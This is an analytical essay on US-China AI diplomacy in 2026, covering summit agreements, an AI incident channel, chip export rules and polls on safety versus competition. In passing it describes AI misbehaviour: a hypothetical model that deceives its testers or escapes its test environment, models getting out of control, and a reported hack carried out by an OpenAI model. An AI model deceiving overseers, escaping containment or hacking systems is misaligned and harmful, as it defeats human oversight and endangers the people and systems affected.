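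Her argument can justify a dialogue to someone who has no interest in the danger to humanity, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to reveal as little as possible. Meetings that both sides attend to look for each other's weaknesses may continue for years without making any AI system safer, though they could keep a channel open for an emergency.

Hawks may be easier to persuade to support verification research than a treaty. The United States would need ways to detect secret AI projects if it signed an agreement, and by Adler's reasoning it would need them just as much if it won the race. A senator who opposes any agreement could therefore still vote to pay for the research. If Congress doesn't fund it, hawks will be able to say correctly in two years that verification isn't ready.

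## What happened when Washington and Beijing tried both in 2026?

The American and Chinese governments began cooperating on AI risks in 2026 without any such checks. By late November their presidents had met three times and agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for warning each other about incidents, but neither had agreed to slow AI development. The United States tightened its chip controls in the week of the third meeting.

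### Earlier attempts

The first government-to-government talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes them as "setting up the table", with no concrete results. President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They offered no way to verify this, and neither country was likely to want a machine making that decision anyway. Biden left office two months later. In May 2026, analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai were still discussing whether the two countries could resume official talks.

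### Beijing in May

Trump met Xi in Beijing in mid-May 2026. On 14 May, Scott Bessent said the two governments would establish an AI safety protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminal gangs, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). This is probably the easiest AI danger for rivals to cooperate on, because neither government benefits if such groups get these models. But even if the protocol fully succeeded, it might not make anyone better at controlling AI.

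Five days later the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the presidents had agreed on a dialogue between the two governments. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, on the need to promote AI's development and improve its governance, but he didn't mention a protocol.

Analysts at Fudan University saw no easing of the rivalry over chips, frontier models and computing power, but thought both governments still found it useful to talk. They also noted that much of the debate before the summit had been about whether Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would join the American delegation. The White House left him off its first list of 16 business leaders, but he was in Beijing for the summit.

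### One agreement, two texts

On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York for talks mainly about trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in a single sentence at the end. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls this the two countries' first AI dialogue, but it was only the first under Trump.

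Xi then made a state visit to Washington. On 24 September he told Trump that the two countries compete in AI but can cooperate even more, and that they should play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other. He wanted them to prevent misuse together and keep AI under human control. Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more, according to *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state agency Sputnik. Earlier that month, Trump had called the danger a "hoax". During the summit he also said that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported in November. Both presidents rejected calls from the American technology industry to slow down, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

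Each government published its own account of what they had agreed. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its sentences on AI. The next day, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released a list of eight outcomes, which Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives in full.

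| Point | White House, 25 September | State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement; "AI" throughout |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits" | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
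| The channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |
| Limits on AI models | None | None |

The two texts are so similar that officials probably negotiated them together. The most visible difference is that the American text uses "SI" where the Chinese text uses "AI". The American term covers all AI, so an "SI incident" and an "AI incident" could be the same thing. But "SI" makes the talks sound as if they are about machines far beyond human ability, and neither text says they are or mentions loss of control.

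The verbs may matter more, because the American version describes the dialogue as already existing, while the Chinese version says the two sides have agreed to create it. Both governments promise a "next" exchange, so they apparently count the New York talks as an earlier one. Both describe the channel only as something they have agreed to set up.

The governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control", as Stan reported. Beijing wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI rules. The two countries can exchange warnings without settling this, but they would have to settle it before setting limits for other countries.

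CBS News reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups because the groups could keep disputes from escalating (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

### What would set off an alert?

An alert about an AI accident has to pass through several hands:

1. A company notices that something has gone wrong with a model.
2. The company tells its own government.
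3. Officials decide that the incident is serious enough to report.
4. They send a warning through the channel.
5. Officials in the other country believe the warning and know what to do about it.

The September texts deal only with step 4. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted at the time that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. Bessent's speech of 10 November added only that the alerts would be about "serious incidents" involving a country's own models. *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises the Treasury's text, lists the channel among the measures the two sides still expected to set up. A week later, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026), there was still no public information about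 who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

The threshold for reporting an incident is hard to set. If only threats to national security counted, as the Americans proposed in New York, officials could treat a model that deceived its testers or briefly escaped its test environment as a company's internal problem, even though the other country would learn the most about loss of control from such accidents. If every odd result counted, the channel would carry hundreds of messages and people would stop reading them.

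The country that had the embarrassing incident would also judge how serious it was. An AI accident might be visible only to the company that caused it. Communication was easier over the nuclear hotline of 1963, because each leader used it to explain what his own forces were doing in a crisis that both sides could already see.

### New chip controls, four days before the meeting

On 15 November, four days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department announced a rule against Chinese companies using American AI chips in other countries' data centres. Until then, Chinese companies that couldn't buy the chips could often rent them abroad. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sets out the details. The department filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November, the day of the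 meeting.

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the site will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work over several sites. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

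The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. The stated reason is that the chips might end up in China. Brazil and Indonesia had joined China's new AI organisation in July. The law firm's account doesn't link the licence requirement to their membership, but Chinese diplomats who complain about American barriers to developing countries can now cite the rule as an example.

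The rule also made a smaller change relevant to the danger to humanity, formally removing most of a Biden-era regulation, including its export controls on model weights. The practical effect is small because the Trump administration had already stopped enforcing that regulation in May 2025, but controls on weights could have helped with the aim of the May protocol.

The rule could also help with verification, though that isn't its purpose. Data centre operators now have a strong reason to find out who their large customers are and who owns them, which inspectors under an agreement would also need to know.

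The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, even though the Commerce Department issued it. Bessent's Treasury was therefore in charge of the AI talks and also helped write the new restrictions.

### An hour in Shenzhen

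Xi greeted Trump at the airport, the first time he had done so for a foreign leader, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). On 19 November they talked for about an hour. Trump told Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge" the two countries would never have a problem. Xi spoke of managing differences.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. BigGo Finance aggregates other outlets' news and doesn't explain what the guardrails are. The phrase is poor evidence of a new agreement, especially as Trump had resisted guardrails two months earlier.

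The next day Bessent described a more definite result. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He put the agreement in three ways:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
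- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The first version is much broader than the others and would cover a drone that picks its own target, which the third would probably allow. "Involved" is a weak word, because an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's plan is involved in the decision. The Lima statement of 2024 applied only to nuclear weapons, but it referred to human control. The new commitment extends to other military action but requires less. Neither came with any means of checking compliance.

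### What was working by late November

| Measure | Status by 20 November | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol on non-state actors | Announced in May | A text; neither September list mentions it |
| AI dialogue | Agreed; officials and presidents have discussed AI | Members, an agenda, a published result |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Staff, a threshold, rules for replying |
| Exchange of testing methods | Expected, according to Bessent | A date, and a list of what each side would share |
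| Humans in military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | Exact wording, any way to check |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Reported by BigGo Finance | Any content |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication | The two militaries agreed in September to conclude one | The memorandum |
| American chip rule | In force since 19 November | Licences for existing data centres |

The dialogue held its November exchange if the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen counts as one. The Korea Times had suggested in September that it would, and the presidents talked about superintelligence there. If the exchange was meant to be a meeting of specialists to compare how they test models, there was no sign of one when Bessent listed the results of the trip on 20 November.

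The chip rule is the only item in the table that was clearly operating, partly because one government can make a rule by itself, while a channel needs two. A fairer comparison for the channel is the Board of Trade, another joint body, which the presidents chartered in May 2026. It held its first formal meeting by video on 13 November, according to Ng. At that pace, an incident channel agreed in September would start working around March 2027, so the delay so far doesn't prove that either government has lost interest.

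### What did either side give up?

Neither country gave up any of its position in the race. The United States did not delay a model, accept an inspection or relax its export controls. It still licensed sales of the H200 chip, but of nothing more advanced. China accepted no limits on its developers. A promise to keep humans involved in major military operations is a small concession, since few generals want to hand a whole operation over to a machine. Sharing testing methods could be a larger one if it revealed how a laboratory finds its models' weaknesses, but the two sides had said only that they expected to do so.

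China did make one small concession. In 2024 it had suspended nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan, and it could have done the same over chips. Instead, Xi met Trump on the day the new rule took effect. He may have had other reasons for the meeting, since he was hosting a regional summit and wanted to extend a tariff truce. China may also care less about American chips than it used to. Bessent noted that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while trying to build their own chips.

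The record leans towards rivalry when judged by the signs of collapse. The chip rule has a numerical threshold, a deadline and a licensing system, while the AI agreements have one deadline and no thresholds. Neither September text includes the two countries' shared aim of keeping models from non-state actors, though Xi's remarks about misuse come close. But the dialogue was only a few months old, so this is weak evidence of collapse.

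### Two tracks in one department

The talks and the restrictions did not visibly obstruct each other. The new rule went ahead even though the Shenzhen meeting was approaching, and the meeting still took place. On 20 November, Bessent defended keeping the two separate, saying that the agreement on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition" and that competition would not affect it.

Bessent didn't keep the two entirely separate, though. AI-assisted hacking threatens both countries and would be an obvious subject for the new dialogue, but in the same interview he said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

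A government most worried about losing control of AI could have held back the rule and offered to soften it in exchange for, say, access to Chinese test results. Washington instead published it before the meeting. If Bessent is right that China talks only because America is ahead, anything that protects the lead also protects the talks. But by that reasoning, every restriction helps cooperation and none is ever worth trading away. Domestic politics may explain the timing better than strategy. Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight of the administration's chip policy.

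Outside analysts mostly expected the strain to grow. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported their view that the chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and Washington's changing politics would test the détente. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that starting with something easy could build trust. This is a reasonable way to repair a relationship, but farm trade gives the two governments little practice at telling each other when one of their AI models has escaped.

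The two tracks could still conflict in the incident channel. Suppose that, after the February deadline, a Chinese company rents 2,000 H100s from an unlicensed data centre in Malaysia and loses control of a model there. Promptly warning Washington would be the right response to the shared danger, but it would also reveal where the chips were, and Beijing would have to expect the company to lose them. Washington could reduce this problem by promising not to use alerts to enforce export controls, much as some aviation regulators don't punish pilots who report their own mistakes. Neither government's September text contains such a promise.

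Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Their tariff truce runs out on 10 January, and the deadline for existing data centres follows five weeks later. If Beijing suspends the AI talks in response to the chip rule, it will probably do so once the truce is settled and Chinese companies start losing access to computers they already use.

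## Do audiences who hear both messages keep both?

Presidents can hold safety talks and fight over chips in the same week, but a threat justifies exceptional measures only when an audience accepts it as a threat. Most Americans seem to accept both threats, and most prefer safety rules to speed when pollsters make them choose. It is less clear how hearing one message affects a person's belief in the other.

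### Safety rules or speed?

In 2025 the polling company Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, surveyed Americans about AI. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep safety and data security rules "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Republicans supported keeping the rules almost as much as Democrats did (79% and 88%).

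Gallup didn't mention China in that question, and "safety and data security" could mean privacy as easily as runaway AI. Other pollsters made the competition more explicit:

- The polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,299 registered voters in March 2025 and published the results in *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* (2025).
- Fox News released a poll of voters in December 2025 that named China.
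- The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 for AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026).
- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of adults, came out on 30 September, after weeks of news about rogue AI agents.

| Poll | Cautious answer | Other answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Keep safety and data security rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
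| Change Research, March 2025 | "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation" | Fewer rules, to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if risk increases | 62% to 20% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach, to manage risks | Rapid development, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | More government review of advanced models before release | No new review requirements, to help American companies develop AI quickly | 69% to 19% |
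| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Require independent safety standards, even if they slow AI | Oppose the requirement | 86% to 9% |

These pollsters asked different groups at different times, so the gap between 62% and 80% doesn't measure the effect of any particular phrase. In every poll, though, more respondents chose caution.

In addition, most of the people Gallup asked to accept slower AI development may have wanted it anyway. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults that AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute, ran from 24 to 28 September. In it, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly.

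Polls give mixed results on whether Americans still support restricting AI when doing so could let China take the lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of the 2,702 registered voters polled by Change Research in April 2026 chose stricter rules, even if China might take the lead as a result. But Public First (2025) found Americans "torn" over whether slowing AI would be worth it if it let China take the lead. In a 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, more people saw a greater danger in the Chinese Communist Party leading the world in AI than in rapid American development. Naming the Party weakened support for restrictions, though only a minority favored rapid development.

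Even the harder test has a flaw, because many Americans don't think their country is ahead in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, found that 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12% thought the United States was, although the best American models were ahead. Someone who believes China is already winning gives up little by choosing rules that might let it win.

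### One poll, two headlines

AIPI asked its respondents twice about a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's. When the alternative was no regulation, they preferred the ban by 63% to 17%. When the alternative was mandatory "guardrails", they preferred the guardrails by 66% to 21%. Campaigners could therefore cite the same poll as evidence for or against public support for a ban.

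Other polls on a pause vary in the same way. A survey of about 2,000 adults in autumn 2025 for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that just under two-thirds wanted development to wait for proof of safety. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

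Poll results on China depend on the answer scale. Vigers and Lall report Gallup's finding that 79% of Americans thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Pew Research Center found that 43% considered American leadership "extremely" or "very" important and another 34% "somewhat" important. The combined 77% is close to Gallup's figure, but citing only the 43% would make the public seem much less hawkish.

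AP-NORC's poll is more useful for comparing the two threats because it measured both on one scale. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

### Can one person hold both views?

Many people clearly keep both. In AIPI's poll, 84% agreed that there was a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should address it. On another question, 71% gave priority to keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining a strategic advantage. At least 55% of respondents must have given both answers (84 + 71 − 100). Swartz also concludes that voters hold both priorities.

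However, the overlap doesn't show which threat people would put first if the two conflicted. AIPI's question offered freedom for AI developers, not safety, as the alternative to strategic advantage, so a person could give both answers without contradiction. The question on losing control also combined a claim about danger with a demand on Congress, and some people may have agreed mainly with the demand.

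The risk of losing control of AI seems to divide the parties less than China does. In AIPI's poll, 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans agreed with the statement on control, while 61% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans supported export controls on AI. Pew Research Center found a wider gap on American leadership, which 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered extremely or very important. A sponsor who adds a message about China to a safety bill to attract both parties may therefore be adding the one that divides voters more.

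People can fear China's AI and still be willing to bargain with China. The Reagan Institute's *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026) interviewed 1,254 adults in May and June and asked part of the sample its questions about China. Of those, 75% were concerned about China developing more advanced AI than the United States. Yet 48% supported, and 44% opposed, a trade deal that would ease limits on selling China advanced technology with possible military uses. In return, China would supply rare earth minerals and buy more American farm products. People might judge a deal that offered inspections in return differently.

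AIPI gave its respondents a version of both messages before asking about international agreements. They read that loss of control doesn't stop at borders, and that an agreement could slow the United States while China carried on without restrictions. They then supported shared safety standards with other countries by 55% to 26%. This is encouraging for combined positions, but the argument in favour was about coordinating with allies, not with China. AIPI also had no comparison group that read only one of the arguments, so we can't tell how much the warning about China reduced support.

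The University of Maryland (2025) used a similar method with 1,202 adults in July and August 2025. Participants found the argument that regulation could harm innovation persuasive, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals to regulate AI and a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Such a treaty would not affect most of the race to AGI.

### What the experiments tested

Choosing at random who hears a message lets experimenters separate its effect from the opinions people already had. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best-known experiments on AI warnings. They tested whether talk of human extinction makes people care less about problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

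In three online experiments, more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain read different accounts of AI and then reported their concerns. Those who read dramatic warnings remained just as worried about present harms. Participants were also more concerned about present harms than about extinction.

Hoes and Gilardi studied messages about extinction and bias. Both are reasons to be careful with AI, so a person who worries about both can support the same rules, while someone who worries about both China and loss of control may have to choose between speeding up and slowing down. The study also measured concern, and people can stay concerned about a danger while voting for a policy that ignores it.

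An older experiment comes closer. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, divided Americans at random into four groups. Everyone first read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. The others read a short news article with one of these messages:

- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a national security official.
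- The arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The arms race could raise that risk, and AI should serve all people, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking.

Participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this worsened the race, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. On average they weakly agreed with both. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so one answer barely predicted the other.

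The article with Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. Its readers were also more likely to treat investment and cooperation as alternatives. None of the articles, including the one about staying ahead of China, had any other clear effect. Perhaps people hold both views comfortably until someone explains that the policies conflict. But the Hawking article also warned of catastrophic war and changed little. With three articles and two questions, one apparent effect could also be due to chance.

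The experiment can't show whether audiences keep both messages about AGI. The danger in the articles was war, not loss of control, and no group read an article that combined the two sides. Even the comparison group had read about the race. The experiment also took place years before ChatGPT, when few participants had used anything like today's AI.

Research on China that doesn't involve AI suggests that the rivalry message can be powerful. In *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?*, messages about a threat from China moved Democrats' and Republicans' foreign policy views in parallel, whoever delivered them, but did not reduce dislike between members of the two parties. In a much smaller experiment, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 people from a LessWrong chat group estimated how likely the United States and China were to cooperate. About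 half first imagined being a president who hears of a Chinese AI breakthrough, and this group gave higher estimates. The sample is too small to support that result and comes from one online community, and the estimates don't show whether participants wanted cooperation.

### The audience in government

A few hundred officials and legislators may be the most important audience for a chip rule or a pause, and they often disagree with the public. In AP-NORC's poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. But 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans, so voters who want more caution have no obvious party to vote for.

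Some people in government had heard both messages for years. One was Jason Matheny, who appears in Transformer's account of how Washington came to see AI as a race. He had researched existential risk at Oxford and also worked at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. After the release of ChatGPT, senior members of the Biden administration became more concerned about AGI, and the strategy that emerged was to do everything possible to stop China from developing it first.

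Despite this apparent collapse, the administration's members may have kept both concerns and acted on them through different departments. The same administration issued the 2023 executive order, which dealt far more with regulation than with military uses. We also can't tell what effect a message had from the careers of a few officials, because people who already worried about China may have been more likely to get those jobs.

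### The missing experiment

To find out whether one message weakens the other, researchers would need to assign people at random to four groups. One would read only about the threat from China, one only about loss of control, one about both, and one about neither. Everyone would then answer the same policy questions.

The table shows two possible results for a treaty under which foreign inspectors could visit AI data centres. The numbers are invented.

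| What people read | Support if both messages keep their effect | Support if the China message prevails |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 50% |
| China only | 40% | 40% |
| Loss of control only | 62% | 62% |
| Both | 52% | 41% |

On its own, the China message lowers support by 10 points, from 50% to 40%, and the message about losing control raises it by 12. If both kept their full effect, support among people who read both would be 52%. If it were 41%, the message about losing control would have added only one point to the 40% support that the China message produces alone, which would count as collapse in an audience.

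With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on that 11-point shortfall would be about 6 points either way. An experiment of this size could therefore detect a collapse as severe as the one in the table but would probably miss a mild one.

The researchers should also ask about export controls, in case people who read both messages forget about China instead. They would need at least two versions of the combined message, because "win the race so that we can be careful" and "make a deal with China so that both can be careful" could have opposite effects. For a survey of Republican voters, ARI (2026) wrote a message between the two, in which Trump would "sit across the table from China" and force it to accept American rules on AI.

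It would help to include choices that require participants to give something up, since people can express concern about China without acting on it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* notes that DeepSeek's chat program became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's American stores after its release in January 2025. Participants could, for instance, divide a fixed budget between inspections and a faster American programme, which would force them to rank the two threats.

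Officials would be harder to recruit than the public, but a sample of a few hundred congressional staff would be better evidence of what Washington is likely to do. A Chinese version of the study would also be valuable. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of seven countries, support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. But Chinese respondents may feel differently about rules that would stop their own companies while American companies were still ahead.

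## Do combined positions reliably turn into rivalry?

Most Americans seem able to hold both fears, but a government can hold both and still act on only one, and critics of the race story often expect this. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the risks of an actual AI race and of merely describing AI as a race. They worried about careless development and conflict, and looked for other descriptions that would encourage collaboration. Contributors to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge, also object to the race story. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, they think the story is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can be self-fulfilling.

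If they are right, anyone who adds China to a warning about humanity will probably end up with a race. There are at least five possible reasons for this:

1. Rivalry has ministries, budgets and contractors, while the shared danger has few.
2. Governments can see a rival's progress, but loss of control remains uncertain.
3. "We will stop if they stop" becomes a reason never to stop.
4. Officials turn safety measures into tools of national advantage.
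5. Each country takes the other's warnings for a ploy.

### Ministries, budgets and contractors

The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, had pushed for more spending to counter China. Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. By comparison, the safety review office proposed in the Dominance Act would have received $50 million, and Congress never created it. These figures don't prove that the lobbying worked, since AI was improving quickly and the Pentagon had other reasons to want it.

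A lack of institutions also affected diplomacy in September 2026. American officials had wanted a joint working group on AI, staffed by people with technical expertise and the authority to negotiate. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reported that, after many delays, AI became one subject in trade talks. Trade officials on both sides already met regularly, which probably made this the easy solution.

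But financial incentives don't always encourage rivalry. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review, puts the cost of American chip controls to companies such as Nvidia, Intel and ASML at hundreds of billions of dollars. Nvidia has lobbied against those controls, which are Washington's main measure against Chinese AI.

Work on the shared danger also has a wealthy funder. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, paid for work at RAND and at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre. It also funded a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. (The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also the main funder of Transformer, which reported all this.) Several people from the research centre then helped design the chip controls on China, so money meant to prevent catastrophe contributed to a policy against a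 rival. Budgets therefore explain how many people work on each threat better than they explain what those people decide.

### What governments can see

A rival's progress in AI is harder to see than it seems because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI as they would planes or missiles. A 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warned that two earlier generations of leading scientists had rushed to compete in races that did not exist. Einstein and Leo Szilard, who had urged the United States to work on the atomic bomb, later called their involvement the greatest mistake of their lives.

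Ó hÉigeartaigh made a similar argument about AI in 2025. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that the story of China and the United States racing to dominate the world "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". He thought the real race to AGI was among companies based mostly in the United States. Transformer, drawing on a later paper that he co-wrote, adds that China's main AI plan doesn't mention AGI, and that the Chinese government had not concentrated the country's computing power in one place, as a state project to build AGI would require.

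This description was reasonable in 2025 but may be out of date. The best Chinese models were close behind American ones by October 2026, and at least one DeepSeek researcher now describes his own work as part of an arms race. The story of an arms race began as fiction, but it could have become true partly because people believed it.

Loss of control has also become easier to see. After OpenAI's model carried out a hack in July 2026, officials no longer had to rely on thought experiments. The difference in visibility is therefore the weakest of the five causes, since it depends on evidence that changes from year to year. A difference in blame may last longer, because voters can see if China overtakes the United States but can't see that a president has prevented a catastrophe.

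### "We will stop if they stop"

Vice President J. D. Vance has warned that if America paused AI to work on safety, people could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", according to Lawfare. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, describes the result as reluctance to accept strict limits at home unless adversaries make similar commitments.

A government can sincerely promise to hold back if its rival does, and in an assurance game that is the sensible policy. But if each government waits for the other to move first, neither may ever become confident enough to hold back, even though both would accept the same deal. The promise helps only if someone has worked out what counts as stopping, who will check, and when both sides will stop.

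Beijing has a version of the same problem. Abiri notes that China's 2023 draft rules on generative AI would have required licences across the board, a requirement the final rules dropped. Reuters judged the final version "far less onerous" and reported that Beijing wanted to support the industry. Abiri admits that the evidence about Chinese motives is circumstantial. The final rules also kept security assessments and controls on political content, which China imposed without waiting for the United States to act, so a government evidently doesn't need reciprocity for rules it wants for its own reasons.

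Appeals to competition with China also fail sometimes. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. But in 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws, even though the ban's supporters warned that the United States would lose the race without it. In California, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website that said a safety testing bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed that bill in 2024, but mainly because it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. A year later he signed a narrower law on catastrophic risk.

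These defeats concerned testing, reporting and the powers of states, however, and not a pause.

### Safety measures as tools of advantage

The best example of this cause is the control of computing power. Triolo traces the idea to people who worried about dangerous AI in general, including the researchers who wrote a 2018 report on its malicious use. They saw that governments could use advanced chips to control who built powerful systems. In 2021 and 2022 the discussion shifted from misuse by anyone to misuse by China. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted chip sales to China, so a control that could have applied to every developer applied only to China's.

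Dario Amodei moved in a similar direction. In 2017 he warned that a US-China race could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Triolo contrasts this with his later support for staying ahead of China. Amodei could reply that the controls are meant to prevent a close race, and that in 2026 he asked for binding rules on American companies too. Still, only the limits on China were law by early December.

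Sometimes the word "safety" changes meaning. Transformer reported that Scott Bessent wrote in 2026 that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard. By that definition, an American lead counts as safe regardless of how American companies behave.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, find the same process in technical language. Engineers use the term "safety case" for a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. "Acceptably" means that the system meets a threshold society has already agreed on. Under the strictest of four standard levels, for example, a protective system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. AI companies have borrowed the term for much vaguer claims that give no number, such as that a model won't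 cause "large-scale catastrophe". Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies and AI safety organisations use fear of China, along with speculation about extinction, to justify military use of unreliable systems.

On this account, the shared-threat framing helps cause its own collapse, because "AI could end the world" easily becomes "so we must get it first". Abiri calls this reasoning the "race-to-safe-first" thesis and replies that the winner could not keep a dangerous system to itself. The weights of an early Meta model leaked soon after the company shared them with researchers, and by his figures the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This is a good answer to anyone who expects a long lead, but it is less convincing if a laboratory has much better security than Meta had, or if a system improves within weeks.

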